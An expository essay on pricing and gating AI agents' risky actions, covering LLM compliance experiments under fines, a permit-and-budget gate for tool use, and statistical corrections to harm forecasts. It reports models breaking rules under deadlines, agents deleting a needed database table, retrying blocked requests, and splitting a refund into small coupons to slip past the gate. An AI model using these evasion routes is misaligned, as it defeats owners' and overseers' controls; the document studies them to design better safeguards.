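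News about enforcement could also affect compliance more than the fine did. Under the informational rule and the small fine, telling the models that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok and from 12% to 80% in Gemini. A higher chance of being caught can't fully explain this, because even a certain fine would be no larger than the saving. The models may have predicted further consequences or treated the news as evidence that the rule was serious. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the effect was statistically significant in only two models.

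Deadlines reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less under the informational rule and the small fine. Okamoto and colleagues treat this as a weakness shared by all the models. The deterrence condition also predicts it, because the fine was smaller than the saving. Certified vendors took a week to deliver, so a deadline increased the gain from breaking the rule. More worryingly, most models still complied less than half the time after being instructed to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked, and only Qwen returned to 100%.

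That instruction helped much more against other kinds of pressure, though its effect depended on the model. At the two lowest levels of enforcement, it raised Grok's compliance by 76 points and GLM's by seven, averaged over nine ways an employee might push for the cheaper vendor. GLM ran without its reasoning mode, which had used up the space for its answers, so its results may understate what it can do.

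### Sanctions over repeated rounds

An after-the-fact charge deters an agent that can predict it, and an agent might learn to predict it from earlier charges. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that small language models learn this way. Groups of four models played ten rounds of a public goods game, and each model received 20 tokens per round. A player could keep each token or put it in a shared pot, which returned 0.4 tokens to every player. Keeping a token instead of contributing it therefore left a player 0.6 tokens better off and the other three a total of 1.2 tokens worse off.

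In one version, players could pay to punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. In experiments with people, this has raised contributions. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and describes the punishment as "inert" for them.

The models' behaviour in the version without punishment suggests a reason. Human contributions in the comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens per round, as people reacted to others who gave less. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. A model that doesn't adjust to what happened in earlier rounds won't change what it does after a fine.

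The models also punished players who contributed, which would weaken the incentive to contribute even for an agent that learned perfectly. If contributors and free riders expect the same punishment, the punishment gives neither a reason to contribute. This is an extreme case of false charges on the safe default.

The largest model did respond to information that Teo stated directly. When told how much the others contributed on average, it contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in that average, depending on the randomness setting. People who cooperate in this way contribute 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more. So a model that learns little from past sanctions may still respond to a posted charge. Teo's results may not extend to stronger models, because none of the tested models reliably stopped cooperating in a known final round, while larger models did in a benchmark that Teo cites.

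Wang and colleagues also ran a repeated simulation in which DeepSeek's chat model played a company and its three workers over four months. The company's goal was to maximise profit, and a simulated legislature could pass laws in response to the workers' complaints. When the legislature closed one loophole, for example by raising a fine, the company responded by exploiting the workers in other ways that no law yet covered.

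The workers were still better off with a legal system that could adapt. Their welfare score averaged 67.5, compared with 58.8 without any law, though there were only six simulations of each and the results varied widely. In another version, 70% of the decisions in the workers' favour were reversed. A company that expects this faces only 30% of the stated penalty on average, and the simulated company exploited its workers more aggressively from the start. It also filed an average of 4.3 lawsuits per simulation, up from 0.8.

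### A toll on each action

Okamoto's fine was a sentence in the instructions, and nobody had to forecast any harm. Chen comes closer to the charge analysed here, in a theory paper and an experimental paper that both appeared in May 2026. The theory paper calls the charge a toll and defines it as:

toll = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default)

The symbol ρ stands for a risk measure, which turns an uncertain loss into a single amount. If ρ is the average, the toll equals the expected harm *h*. Chen's standard choice for ρ is the exponential formula that gives extra weight to severe losses. In both terms, the agent follows the same plan afterwards, so the toll depends on that plan as well as on the default. An action with a high toll under one plan could have a low toll under another that repairs the damage.

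If an action is less risky than the default, the toll is negative, but Chen's system charges zero instead. This prevents owners from collecting subsidies, but it can also leave agents with no reason to take actions that would benefit society. Suppose an action would reduce others' losses from $200 to $150 but cost the agent $30. Society would gain $20, but the agent would be $30 worse off.

Because the charge can't fall below zero, even errors that average zero raise the average charge for nearly harmless actions. Suppose an action does as much harm as the default, and its estimated toll is equally likely to be $20 or minus $20. The estimates average zero, but the charges are $20 and zero, which average $10. The same errors don't raise the average charge for an action whose true toll is $100, because the estimate stays positive.

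### How the system gates actions

The system in *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies the toll to an agent's use of software tools. It sorts actions into seven classes by their effects. Reading data, adding records and making small payments carry no toll. The other four classes each have a fixed safe default: a preview instead of a change to a record, a log entry instead of a deletion, a draft for approval instead of a large payment, and referral to a person instead of a commitment to an outsider on the owner's behalf.

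For each action with a toll, the system reserves the estimated toll plus a safety margin. If this reserve fits within the remaining budget, the system deducts it and issues a permit for that action. Otherwise the agent gets the safe default. The agent has no passwords of its own, so it can't act without a permit. A permit becomes invalid if the relevant data change before the agent uses it.

The design protects the estimate from manipulation by the agent in two ways. The same action in the same state always gets the same reserve, so the agent can't resubmit a request until a random error produces a low one. When a request is unclear, the system considers up to five actions it could mean and uses the highest reserve among them, so the agent can't lower its reserve by being vague.

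Chen's experiments measure which actions this gate allows. The decision doesn't depend on how much an action gains, so an action that gains $10 and one that gains $10,000 get the same decision if they have the same reserve. The experiments therefore don't show agents comparing a toll with a gain.

### The refund simulation

One experiment simulates five customer-service cases: an ordinary refund, a refund flagged for fraud, a small goodwill coupon, a change of address and a request to delete an account. It measures the authority released, giving more weight to riskier classes of action and larger amounts.

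| Budget (reserve units) | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

Without any gate, the average loss is also $302. A cap on the size of each action releases 75% of the authority with a loss of $287. The budget of 700 releases slightly more authority with about half that loss, because the reserve accounts for more than the action's size.

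The loss includes wrongful refunds, fraud and penalties for breaking rules. It also includes a cost for wrongly denying legitimate requests, to account for customers who leave. Chen added this cost because a gate that blocked everything would otherwise have looked perfect.

Even with that cost included, the smallest budget has the lowest loss, so a designer who looked only at the last column would withhold 80% of the agent's authority. Either wrongful denials cost little in these five cases, or the simulation underestimates their cost. The differences between rows are more useful. Raising the budget from 200 to 400 releases another 23% of the authority and adds $10 to the loss, while raising it from 400 to 700 releases another 14% and adds $95. The owner should choose the higher budget only if the extra authority is worth the extra loss, but the simulation doesn't measure the value of that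 authority.

### The database tests

Chen also tested the gate on agents that manage a database. Three models, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, worked through four scenarios without the gate, producing 360 sequences of proposed actions. Chen then replayed these sequences through the gate with different budgets. The models made no new decisions during the replay, so it shows only the effect of the gate.

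At budgets up to 5,500 units, the gate allowed none of the actions that carried a toll, and there was no loss. At 6,250 units, it allowed some changes to records but no deletions of whole tables, and the average loss was $227. At 6,500 units, 53% of the sequences included a destructive action, and the average loss rose to $947. Without a gate, the average loss across the three models was about $1,075, although Chen describes the two losses as matching.

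The jump occurred because deleting a table required a reserve of roughly 6,400 units. With a budget of 6,250, a 3% underestimate would have let the deletion through if the agent hadn't spent any of its budget. With a budget of 500, the deletion would have been blocked even if the forecaster had underestimated the reserve by 90%. Unlike an error in a charge, which always changes the decision for some range of gains, an error in a gated system has no effect unless it moves an action across the limit.

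Chen also replayed recorded agent actions from τ-bench, a public test that simulates customer service at an airline, and found a similar jump. Raising the budget from 500 to 750 units increased the estimated loss from about 25 to 356, because the larger budget covered flight reservations.

Chen states budgets and reserves in reserve units and database losses in dollars, without giving a conversion, so the charges can't be compared directly with the harm. In one task, for example, wrongly deleting a table cost $1,350 and required a reserve of about 6,360 units. Chen also reports that releasing half of the authority took 22 times as much budget for databases as for refunds, but this ratio uses a figure of 6,457 units for databases, while another passage puts it above 8,000.

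### Live agents behind the gate

In a smaller test, the same three models worked on a live database. One task was to remove a table that looked unused but wasn't, and the other was to clean up records marked as out of date. Chen ran each model five times on each task, with and without the gate. Without the gate, every run caused a loss, $1,350 in the first task and $700 in the second. With the gate and a budget of 500 units, none of the 30 runs caused any loss. The harmful actions required more than ten times that budget, so the result confirms that the gate worked but provides little evidence about the accuracy of the toll.

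The models kept making requests after the gate refused one. In the table task, GPT-5.4-mini made an average of 2.0 further requests that carried a toll, and GPT-4.1-mini made 1.0. In the records task, GPT-5.4-mini made 1.2 and GPT-4.1-mini made 2.4. These counts include both repeated requests and alternatives with lower tolls, so they don't show whether a refusal led the models to look for something less harmful.

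With a budget of 6,500 units, the gate could allow the deletion. Both GPT models deleted the table in all five runs. DeepSeek deleted it in only two and didn't propose it in the other three, which reduced its average loss to $540. Without the gate, DeepSeek had caused the full loss in all five runs. The gate's presence may have made it more careful, but a difference of three runs in five could easily be chance. To test whether the toll itself mattered, an experiment could keep the budget high enough to allow the deletion and vary only the toll shown to the model.

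### Splitting a refund

Chen also tested whether splitting an action lowers its charge. A single $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units, so the gate blocked it under a budget of 500. But the system treated payments of up to $50 as harmless, so the customer received the same $500 as ten $50 coupons, which needed no reserve.

Chen's solution is to add up the payments and base the reserve on the running total:

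reserve for the total = 1.5 × (total paid − $50), with a minimum of zero

The charge for each new payment is the increase in this amount. The first $50 coupon is free and the other nine need 75 units each, for a total of 675, the same as for the single refund. Chen's theory paper proves that splitting a payment leaves the total charge unchanged under any such formula. Each step's charge is the new value minus the old one, so the intermediate values cancel and only the starting and final totals matter.

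Adding up the payments isn't enough when there is a budget, because an agent with 500 units could still issue seven coupons, worth $350, before the next one exceeded its budget. Chen therefore has the system calculate the reserve for the whole set before allowing any of it. The reserve for all ten coupons is 675 units, which exceeds the budget, so the gate blocks them all. This requires the system to identify the set in advance, which is easy if the agent requests all the coupons together and much harder if it requests one a day.

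Chen found and closed one other gap, in which the system underpriced a harmful action because it based the price on the request's form instead of its effect.

The running total applies to one merchant, one customer and one period. If the agent sent a $50 coupon to each of ten accounts belonging to the same person, every account would start from zero and the total reserve would again be zero. Chen notes that the proof doesn't cover such cases and suggests rules that combine related accounts. The system then has to forecast which accounts are related, and a mistake in either direction changes the charge. If it wrongly combines ten unrelated customers who are each owed a $50 coupon, it requires a reserve of 675 units for payments that should need none.

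## Correcting a charge whose errors are known

A designer who knows how a forecaster tends to err can set the charge above or below the forecast. The direction of the adjustment depends on more than the forecaster's accuracy.

### The best posted charge

Suppose the system receives a forecast *x* and posts a charge *c*. Raising *c* by a dollar changes the decision only for actions that gain almost exactly *c*. Each one the agent drops costs society a gain of about *c* and saves it the harm. The increase is therefore worthwhile if these marginal actions do more than *c* of harm on average, and a decrease is worthwhile if they do less. At the best charge, neither change helps:

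*c* = average of *h* among actions with forecast *x* and gain *g* = *c*

If gain and harm are unrelated among actions with the same forecast, the marginal actions do the same average harm as the rest, so the best charge is the expected harm given the forecast. This is true whether the gains run evenly from $0 to $200 or cluster near $100, though their spread does affect how much is lost when the charge is wrong.

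Now suppose gain and harm are related. Half of 1,000 actions do $50 of harm and half do $150, and the forecast is $100 for all of them. Gains are spread evenly from $0 to $200 for the less harmful actions and from $0 to $400 for the more harmful ones. At any gain below $200, less harmful actions are twice as common as more harmful ones. The actions whose gain is close to the charge therefore do about $83 of harm on average, so the best charge is about $83. Charging $100 would cost society about $520, because the extra $17 mostly stops less harmful actions.

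Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, derived this rule for a single price charged to people who harm others to different degrees. When demand depends only on price, the price should include an average of the harms, weighted toward people who respond more to the price. Jacobsen and colleagues use the same weights in the regression that they use to set taxes when demand for some products responds more to price than demand for others.

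Sometimes no charge satisfies the condition. If every action's harm exceeds its gain by $20, raising the charge always helps until the agent stops acting. Kang (2024), in *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities*, likewise finds that a ban can be optimal when a regulator can't tax a harm directly and has to tax a good that causes it.

### Shrinking extreme forecasts

Suppose true harm varies across actions around an average of $100, with a standard deviation of $30, and each forecast adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $20. A forecast of $160 could come from a very harmful action or from a less harmful one that the forecaster overestimated. Because very harmful actions are rarer, the true harm is probably below $160. If *m* is the average harm, *d* the standard deviation of true harm and σ that of the noise, and both are normally distributed, the best charge is:

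charge = *m* + (*x* − *m*) × *d*² / (*d*² + σ²)

The weight on the forecast is 900/1,300, or about 0.69, so the system should charge about $142 for a forecast of $160 and about $58 for a forecast of $40. With the usual gains from $0 to $200, charging the raw forecasts loses about $1,000 per 1,000 opportunities, and shrinking them reduces this to about $690. Charging $100 for everything would lose about $2,250.

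Forecasts can need correction even when the forecaster is unbiased, meaning that its forecasts for any given action would average out to the true harm. The system has only the forecast to work from, and forecasts of $160 are $18 too high on average.

Some forecasters already make this adjustment. A language model that knows how much harm similar actions usually do may have moved its forecast towards that figure, and shrinking it again would turn a correct $160 into $142. The system should shrink the forecasts if a regression of recorded harm on them has a slope near 0.69, but not if the slope is near 1.

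Rasmusen (1995) argues in *Predictable and Unpredictable Error in Tort Awards* that courts should moderate extreme measurements of damage for the same reason. In his example, the true damage is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The court measures it one unit too high 20% of the time and one unit too low another 20%. If plaintiffs can predict the error, the court should award 1.75 when it measures 2, and 0.25 when it measures 0.

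In Rasmusen's model, plaintiffs choose whether to sue, much as an agent chooses whether to act. If they can predict the court's measurement, and the court knows the typical damage, the court doesn't need to correct further for their choice, because it adds no information about the damage beyond the measurement. A posted charge likewise needs no further correction for the agent's choice to act when the agent's gain is unrelated to the harm. But if plaintiffs can't predict the court's error, their willingness to pay for a lawsuit suggests that the damage is real, and the court should award 1.24 when it measures 1. That correction could matter for AI agents if victims had to file claims against an agent's owner after the harm.

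Insurers do a similar calculation, called credibility weighting, when a customer has only a short claims record. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026) describes the standard Bühlmann–Straub method, which blends the customer's own record with the average for all customers. The weight on the customer's record is *E*/(*E* + *K*), where *E* is the amount of experience and *K* is a constant that the insurer estimates from all its customers. Suppose *K* is 500 actions, and a new kind of action has averaged $160 of harm over 100 actions, while the average for all kinds is $100. The new kind's own record gets a weight of one sixth, so the charge is $110. If its average is still $160 after 2,000 actions, the charge is $148. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (2026) describes credibility theory as particularly suitable for varied risks with limited individual records, and many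 of an agent's actions are risks of this kind.

Shrinkage fails when it pulls forecasts towards the wrong average. If a $160 forecast is for a database deletion, and deletions do $180 of harm on average with the same spread, the right charge is $166, not $142. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* warns of this problem for customers who differ systematically from the rest, and adds that old claims can pull a price towards a level of risk that no longer exists. An agent's record could likewise become outdated when its owner installs a new model.

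A court that doesn't know the typical damage can't shrink its measurements, because it can't tell which ones are high. Rasmusen mentions a proposal for a large database of past awards that would supply this information. Agents' owners could similarly pool records of harm.

### A margin for search

If an agent can choose among several versions of an action and submits the one with the lowest harm forecast, that forecast will usually be too low. If the versions are equally harmful and their forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, the designer can correct the charge by adding the average shortfall. When the errors have a standard deviation of $20, this shortfall is $17 for three versions, $31 for ten and $50 for a hundred. In the running example with ten versions, the correction reduces the loss per 1,000 opportunities from about $2,710 to $340. This is less than the $1,000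 loss with one version, because the lowest of ten forecasts varies less than a single forecast.

Rasmusen finds that when a court doesn't know the typical damage and plaintiffs can predict its errors, they sue more often when it will overestimate the damage. The court should therefore subtract a margin from every measurement, 0.30 in his example. An agent searching for the best action also selects errors in its favour, but these are forecasts that are too low, so the designer should add a margin to every charge.

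The margin fails if the designer misjudges how many versions the agent considered. A margin set for ten versions raises the loss from $1,000 to about $3,370 if the agent considered only one. If the agent considered a hundred, the same margin leaves the charge $19 too low. The agent can search before it submits anything, so the gate may never receive the rejected versions.

The system can avoid this problem by forecasting the harm again after the agent has chosen a version, and charging the new amount. If the new error is independent of the old one, the charge is right on average however many versions the agent considered. Hu and Tang similarly scored AI systems' starting and revised instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection. This removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about six percentage points. The method works for a charge only if the agent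 can't try another version whenever the new forecast is high.

If the designer knows the typical harm of the versions, shrinking each forecast towards it can replace the margin. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior estimate in this way before choosing. Suppose the harms of ten versions vary around $100 with a standard deviation of $30, and forecast errors have a standard deviation of $20. The lowest forecast averages $45, but the version it belongs to does $62 of harm on average. Shrinking $45 towards $100 gives the correct figure of $62. Adding the $17 shortfall as well would correct the same error twice.

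This correction also depends on using the right average. If the versions average $140 of harm, the one with the lowest forecast does about $102, but shrinking its forecast towards $100 gives a charge of only $89. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that such methods are arguably most sensitive to a wrong starting assumption when someone has selected the best-looking option.

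Hu and Tang refine the calculation for errors that all versions share. Suppose the versions' true harms vary independently around $100 with a standard deviation of $20, and the forecast noise has the same standard deviation, with half its variance shared. If ten forecasts average $60 and the lowest is $50, ordinary shrinkage gives a charge of $75 for the version with the lowest forecast. But ten low forecasts probably reflect a shared error, so Hu and Tang's formula subtracts only 15% of the $40 gap between $100 and the average. It also subtracts 67% of the $10 gap between the average and the lowest forecast, which gives a charge of $87.

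More accurate estimates don't guarantee better results. In one test with 16 questions, shrinkage reduced the average overstatement of the winners' advantage from 5.0 percentage points to 0.6. But over whole runs, an acceptance rule based on such corrections did no better than accepting whatever scored higher.

### Deposits and later settlement

A deposit lets the system charge a cautious amount now and correct it later. Suppose an action does $100 of harm on average but is forecast to do $160. The system takes $160, then refunds any overpayment or bills for any shortfall once the actual harm is known. A risk-neutral agent that gives full weight to later payments expects to pay $100 in total, so the error in the deposit doesn't affect its decision.

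An agent that ignores later refunds treats the whole $160 deposit as the charge and turns down an action that gains $120. Discounting has a similar effect. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, an average refund of $60 ten steps later is worth $21 now, so the agent behaves as if the charge were $139. For an agent that considers only the present, the deposit must equal the best posted charge, and settling later can't improve its decision. Deposits therefore work best for patient agents, which least need an advance charge.

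The settlement also depends on accurate records of harm. If the records capture only half the harm, a patient agent expects to pay $50 instead of $100, and it gains by concealing more of the harm.

Rare disasters require enormous deposits, because an owner who can't pay more than the deposit has no reason to avoid losses beyond it. Covering a possible $1 million loss would take a $1 million deposit. At 5% annual interest, holding that deposit for a month would cost about $4,200, which is more than any action in the running example gains.

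Chen sets aside part of the agent's budget for each action as a reserve against forecast error. To keep the chance of any shortfall below 5% over a series of actions, Chen divides that 5% equally among them, so with 100 actions each gets 0.05%. If forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of $20, the reserve for each action is then $66, compared with $33 if there were only one action. Most of the reserve goes unused, but the system records the unused part for future pricing instead of returning it to the budget. Chen accepts that the agent may therefore run out of budget sooner than its actual losses would justify.

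### Exemptions that reveal harm

An overcharge that stops every action can last indefinitely, because no action takes place that could reveal the error. Randomly exempting some actions from the charge lets the system observe how much harm they do. Suppose a $220 charge stops 1,000 actions that would each do $100 of harm, and the system waives it for 20 of them. With the usual gains, each exempted action gains $100 on average and does $100 of harm, so the test costs society nothing on average. If the harm is easy to measure, the system can then correct the charge, which gains society $25,000 per 1,000 future opportunities.

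The test needs more exempted actions when harm depends on luck. If each action has a 10% chance of causing a $1,000 loss, the average harm over 20 exempted actions has a standard error of $67. Reducing that to $15 takes 400 exempted actions. Until then, credibility weighting shows how far the results so far should move the charge.

A designer can also measure the harm done by marginal actions by varying the charge at random. In the earlier example, where gains run up to $200 for one kind of action and $400 for the other, suppose the system charges $80 per action in one random group of 1,000 opportunities and $90 in another. On average, the higher charge stops 37.5 more actions and prevents $3,125 more harm, or about $83 for each additional action stopped. This is the best charge, and the designer can find it without knowing the agent's gains.

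An agent can exploit exemptions if it can predict them or keep trying. If each request has a 2% chance of exemption, an agent that submits the same harmful action 50 times has a 64% chance of getting it exempted at least once. The system should therefore draw once for each action, not for each request. Limiting exemptions to low-stakes actions reduces the danger, but small refunds provide little evidence about large ones, and the agent may split a large refund into small ones. Exemptions also provide little evidence about disasters so rare that a test would probably contain none.

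### Forecasts that change what happens

A charge changes the agent's behaviour, which makes the forecaster harder to recalibrate. Suppose an action would gain $90 and do $100 of harm, and the forecaster predicts how much harm will actually occur. No prediction can be correct, because the agent will act and do $100 of harm if the prediction is below $90, and will refrain and do no harm if it is above $90.

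*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies such self-defeating forecasts. A correct forecast is possible if it is conditional on a variable that fully accounts for the forecast's effect on the outcome. Here, that variable is the agent's decision, because the harm *if the agent acts* is $100 whatever the forecast.

However, the paper proves that ordinary scoring rules still generally fail to elicit correct forecasts. Under a charge, a forecaster scored only on completed actions could avoid a bad score by predicting so much harm that the agent doesn't act. Scoring it only on actions randomly exempted from the charge would prevent this, because its forecasts wouldn't determine which of those actions go ahead.

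Recalibration also has to account for agents acting more often when the charge is too low. Suppose every action does $100 of harm, and the system charges $80 for half of the opportunities and $120 for the rest. An agent that takes three actions at $80 for every two at $120 pays $96 on average. A designer who added $4 to every charge to close the gap would create a bias, because the charges already average $100 across all opportunities. A designer who compared charge and harm separately at each forecast would see that both charges should be $100.

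Recent work on retraining addresses the wider problem of data that change in response to earlier forecasts. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) recommends combining the initial model with all the data that later forecasts have influenced. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) recalibrate a model repeatedly and prove limits on its risk throughout. A charge creates a further difficulty for both methods, because the actions it stops provide no data on harm.

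### Human review of borderline cases

A human review, like an optional precise charge, is worth paying for only when it could change whether the agent acts. The gate has no figure for the agent's gain, but it can offer reviews for a fee and let the agent decide whether to buy one. Suppose the forecast is $100, the true harm is equally likely to be $80 or $120, and a reviewer can find out which for $4. In the running example, the agent would pay to review the 120 actions with gains between $88 and $112, leaving society $360 better off.

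Review is much less useful when the forecast is very uncertain. If the harm could be anywhere from $10 to $1,000, nearly every gain between $0 and $200 falls within that range, so almost every action would need a review. The reviewer may also know no more about a rare disaster than the forecaster does. Agents that keep retrying blocked actions add to the reviewer's work. When Chen's live system referred blocked table deletions to a person, each run produced an average of 1.8 to 3.0 referrals, depending on the model.

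### When the corrections conflict

Shrinkage raises low forecasts and lowers high ones, while a margin raises them all. The table uses the earlier figures, in which harms vary around $100 by $30 and the noise is $20. The third column adds a margin large enough that the charge is too low only 5% of the time.

| Forecast | Shrunk forecast | Shrunk forecast plus 95% margin | Forecast plus margin for ten equally harmful versions |
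|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $58 | $86 | $71 |
| $100 | $100 | $127 | $131 |
| $160 | $142 | $169 | $191 |

The best charge for a $160 forecast depends on how many versions of the action the agent searched and whether the designer knows the typical harm. If it is the only forecast for the action and the designer knows the typical harm, the best charge is $142. If it is the lowest of ten forecasts for equally harmful versions and the designer doesn't know the typical harm, the best charge is $191, which includes a $31 margin for the search. If the designer knows both the typical harm and that the agent searched ten equally harmful versions, the designer should add the margin first and then shrink the result toward the typical harm. The lowest of ten forecasts is fairly precise once corrected, so it needs less shrinkage than a single forecast, and the charge is about $179.

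If the harms of the ten versions vary independently around $100, shrinkage alone is enough and the charge returns to $142. So the designer needs to know both how many versions of an action there are and whether they are about equally harmful. The 95% margin is worth adding only when an undercharge would harm society much more than an equal overcharge.

The shape of the harm distribution also matters, because ordinary shrinkage can erase a correct warning of disaster. Suppose one action in 100 does $1,000 of harm and the rest do $100. The forecaster predicts $1,000 for every severe action and, by mistake, for 1% of the ordinary ones. About half of its $1,000 forecasts are then correct, so the best charge for them is about $550. If it made this mistake for only 0.1% of ordinary actions, the best charge would be about $920. The designer therefore has to compare how often severe harm occurs with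 how often the forecaster wrongly predicts it. For very rare disasters, the designer may not know either frequency well enough, and must then choose between shrinking the forecast and charging an upper bound by judging which mistake would be worse.

A designer who can't model the errors might adjust the charge until harmful actions fall to a target. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) studies this kind of adjustment when the policy-maker has only noisy estimates of a policy's effects. If the designer wants 100 fewer harmful actions and each extra dollar of charge stops five, the right increase is $20. But if the designer estimates from a noisy test that each dollar stops only one, they would raise the charge by $100.

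They recommend dampening the response. For one charge and one target, this means multiplying the planned change by *e*²/(*e*² + *s*²), where *e* is the estimated effect and *s* its standard error. If *e* is one action per dollar and *s* is 2, a planned $100 increase becomes $20. With an accurate estimate of five actions per dollar and the same *s*, the increase would be $17 instead of $20, so dampening changes little when the estimate is good. They also advise using estimates with little bias even if these are noisier, because the rule corrects for noise of a known size but not for unmeasured bias.
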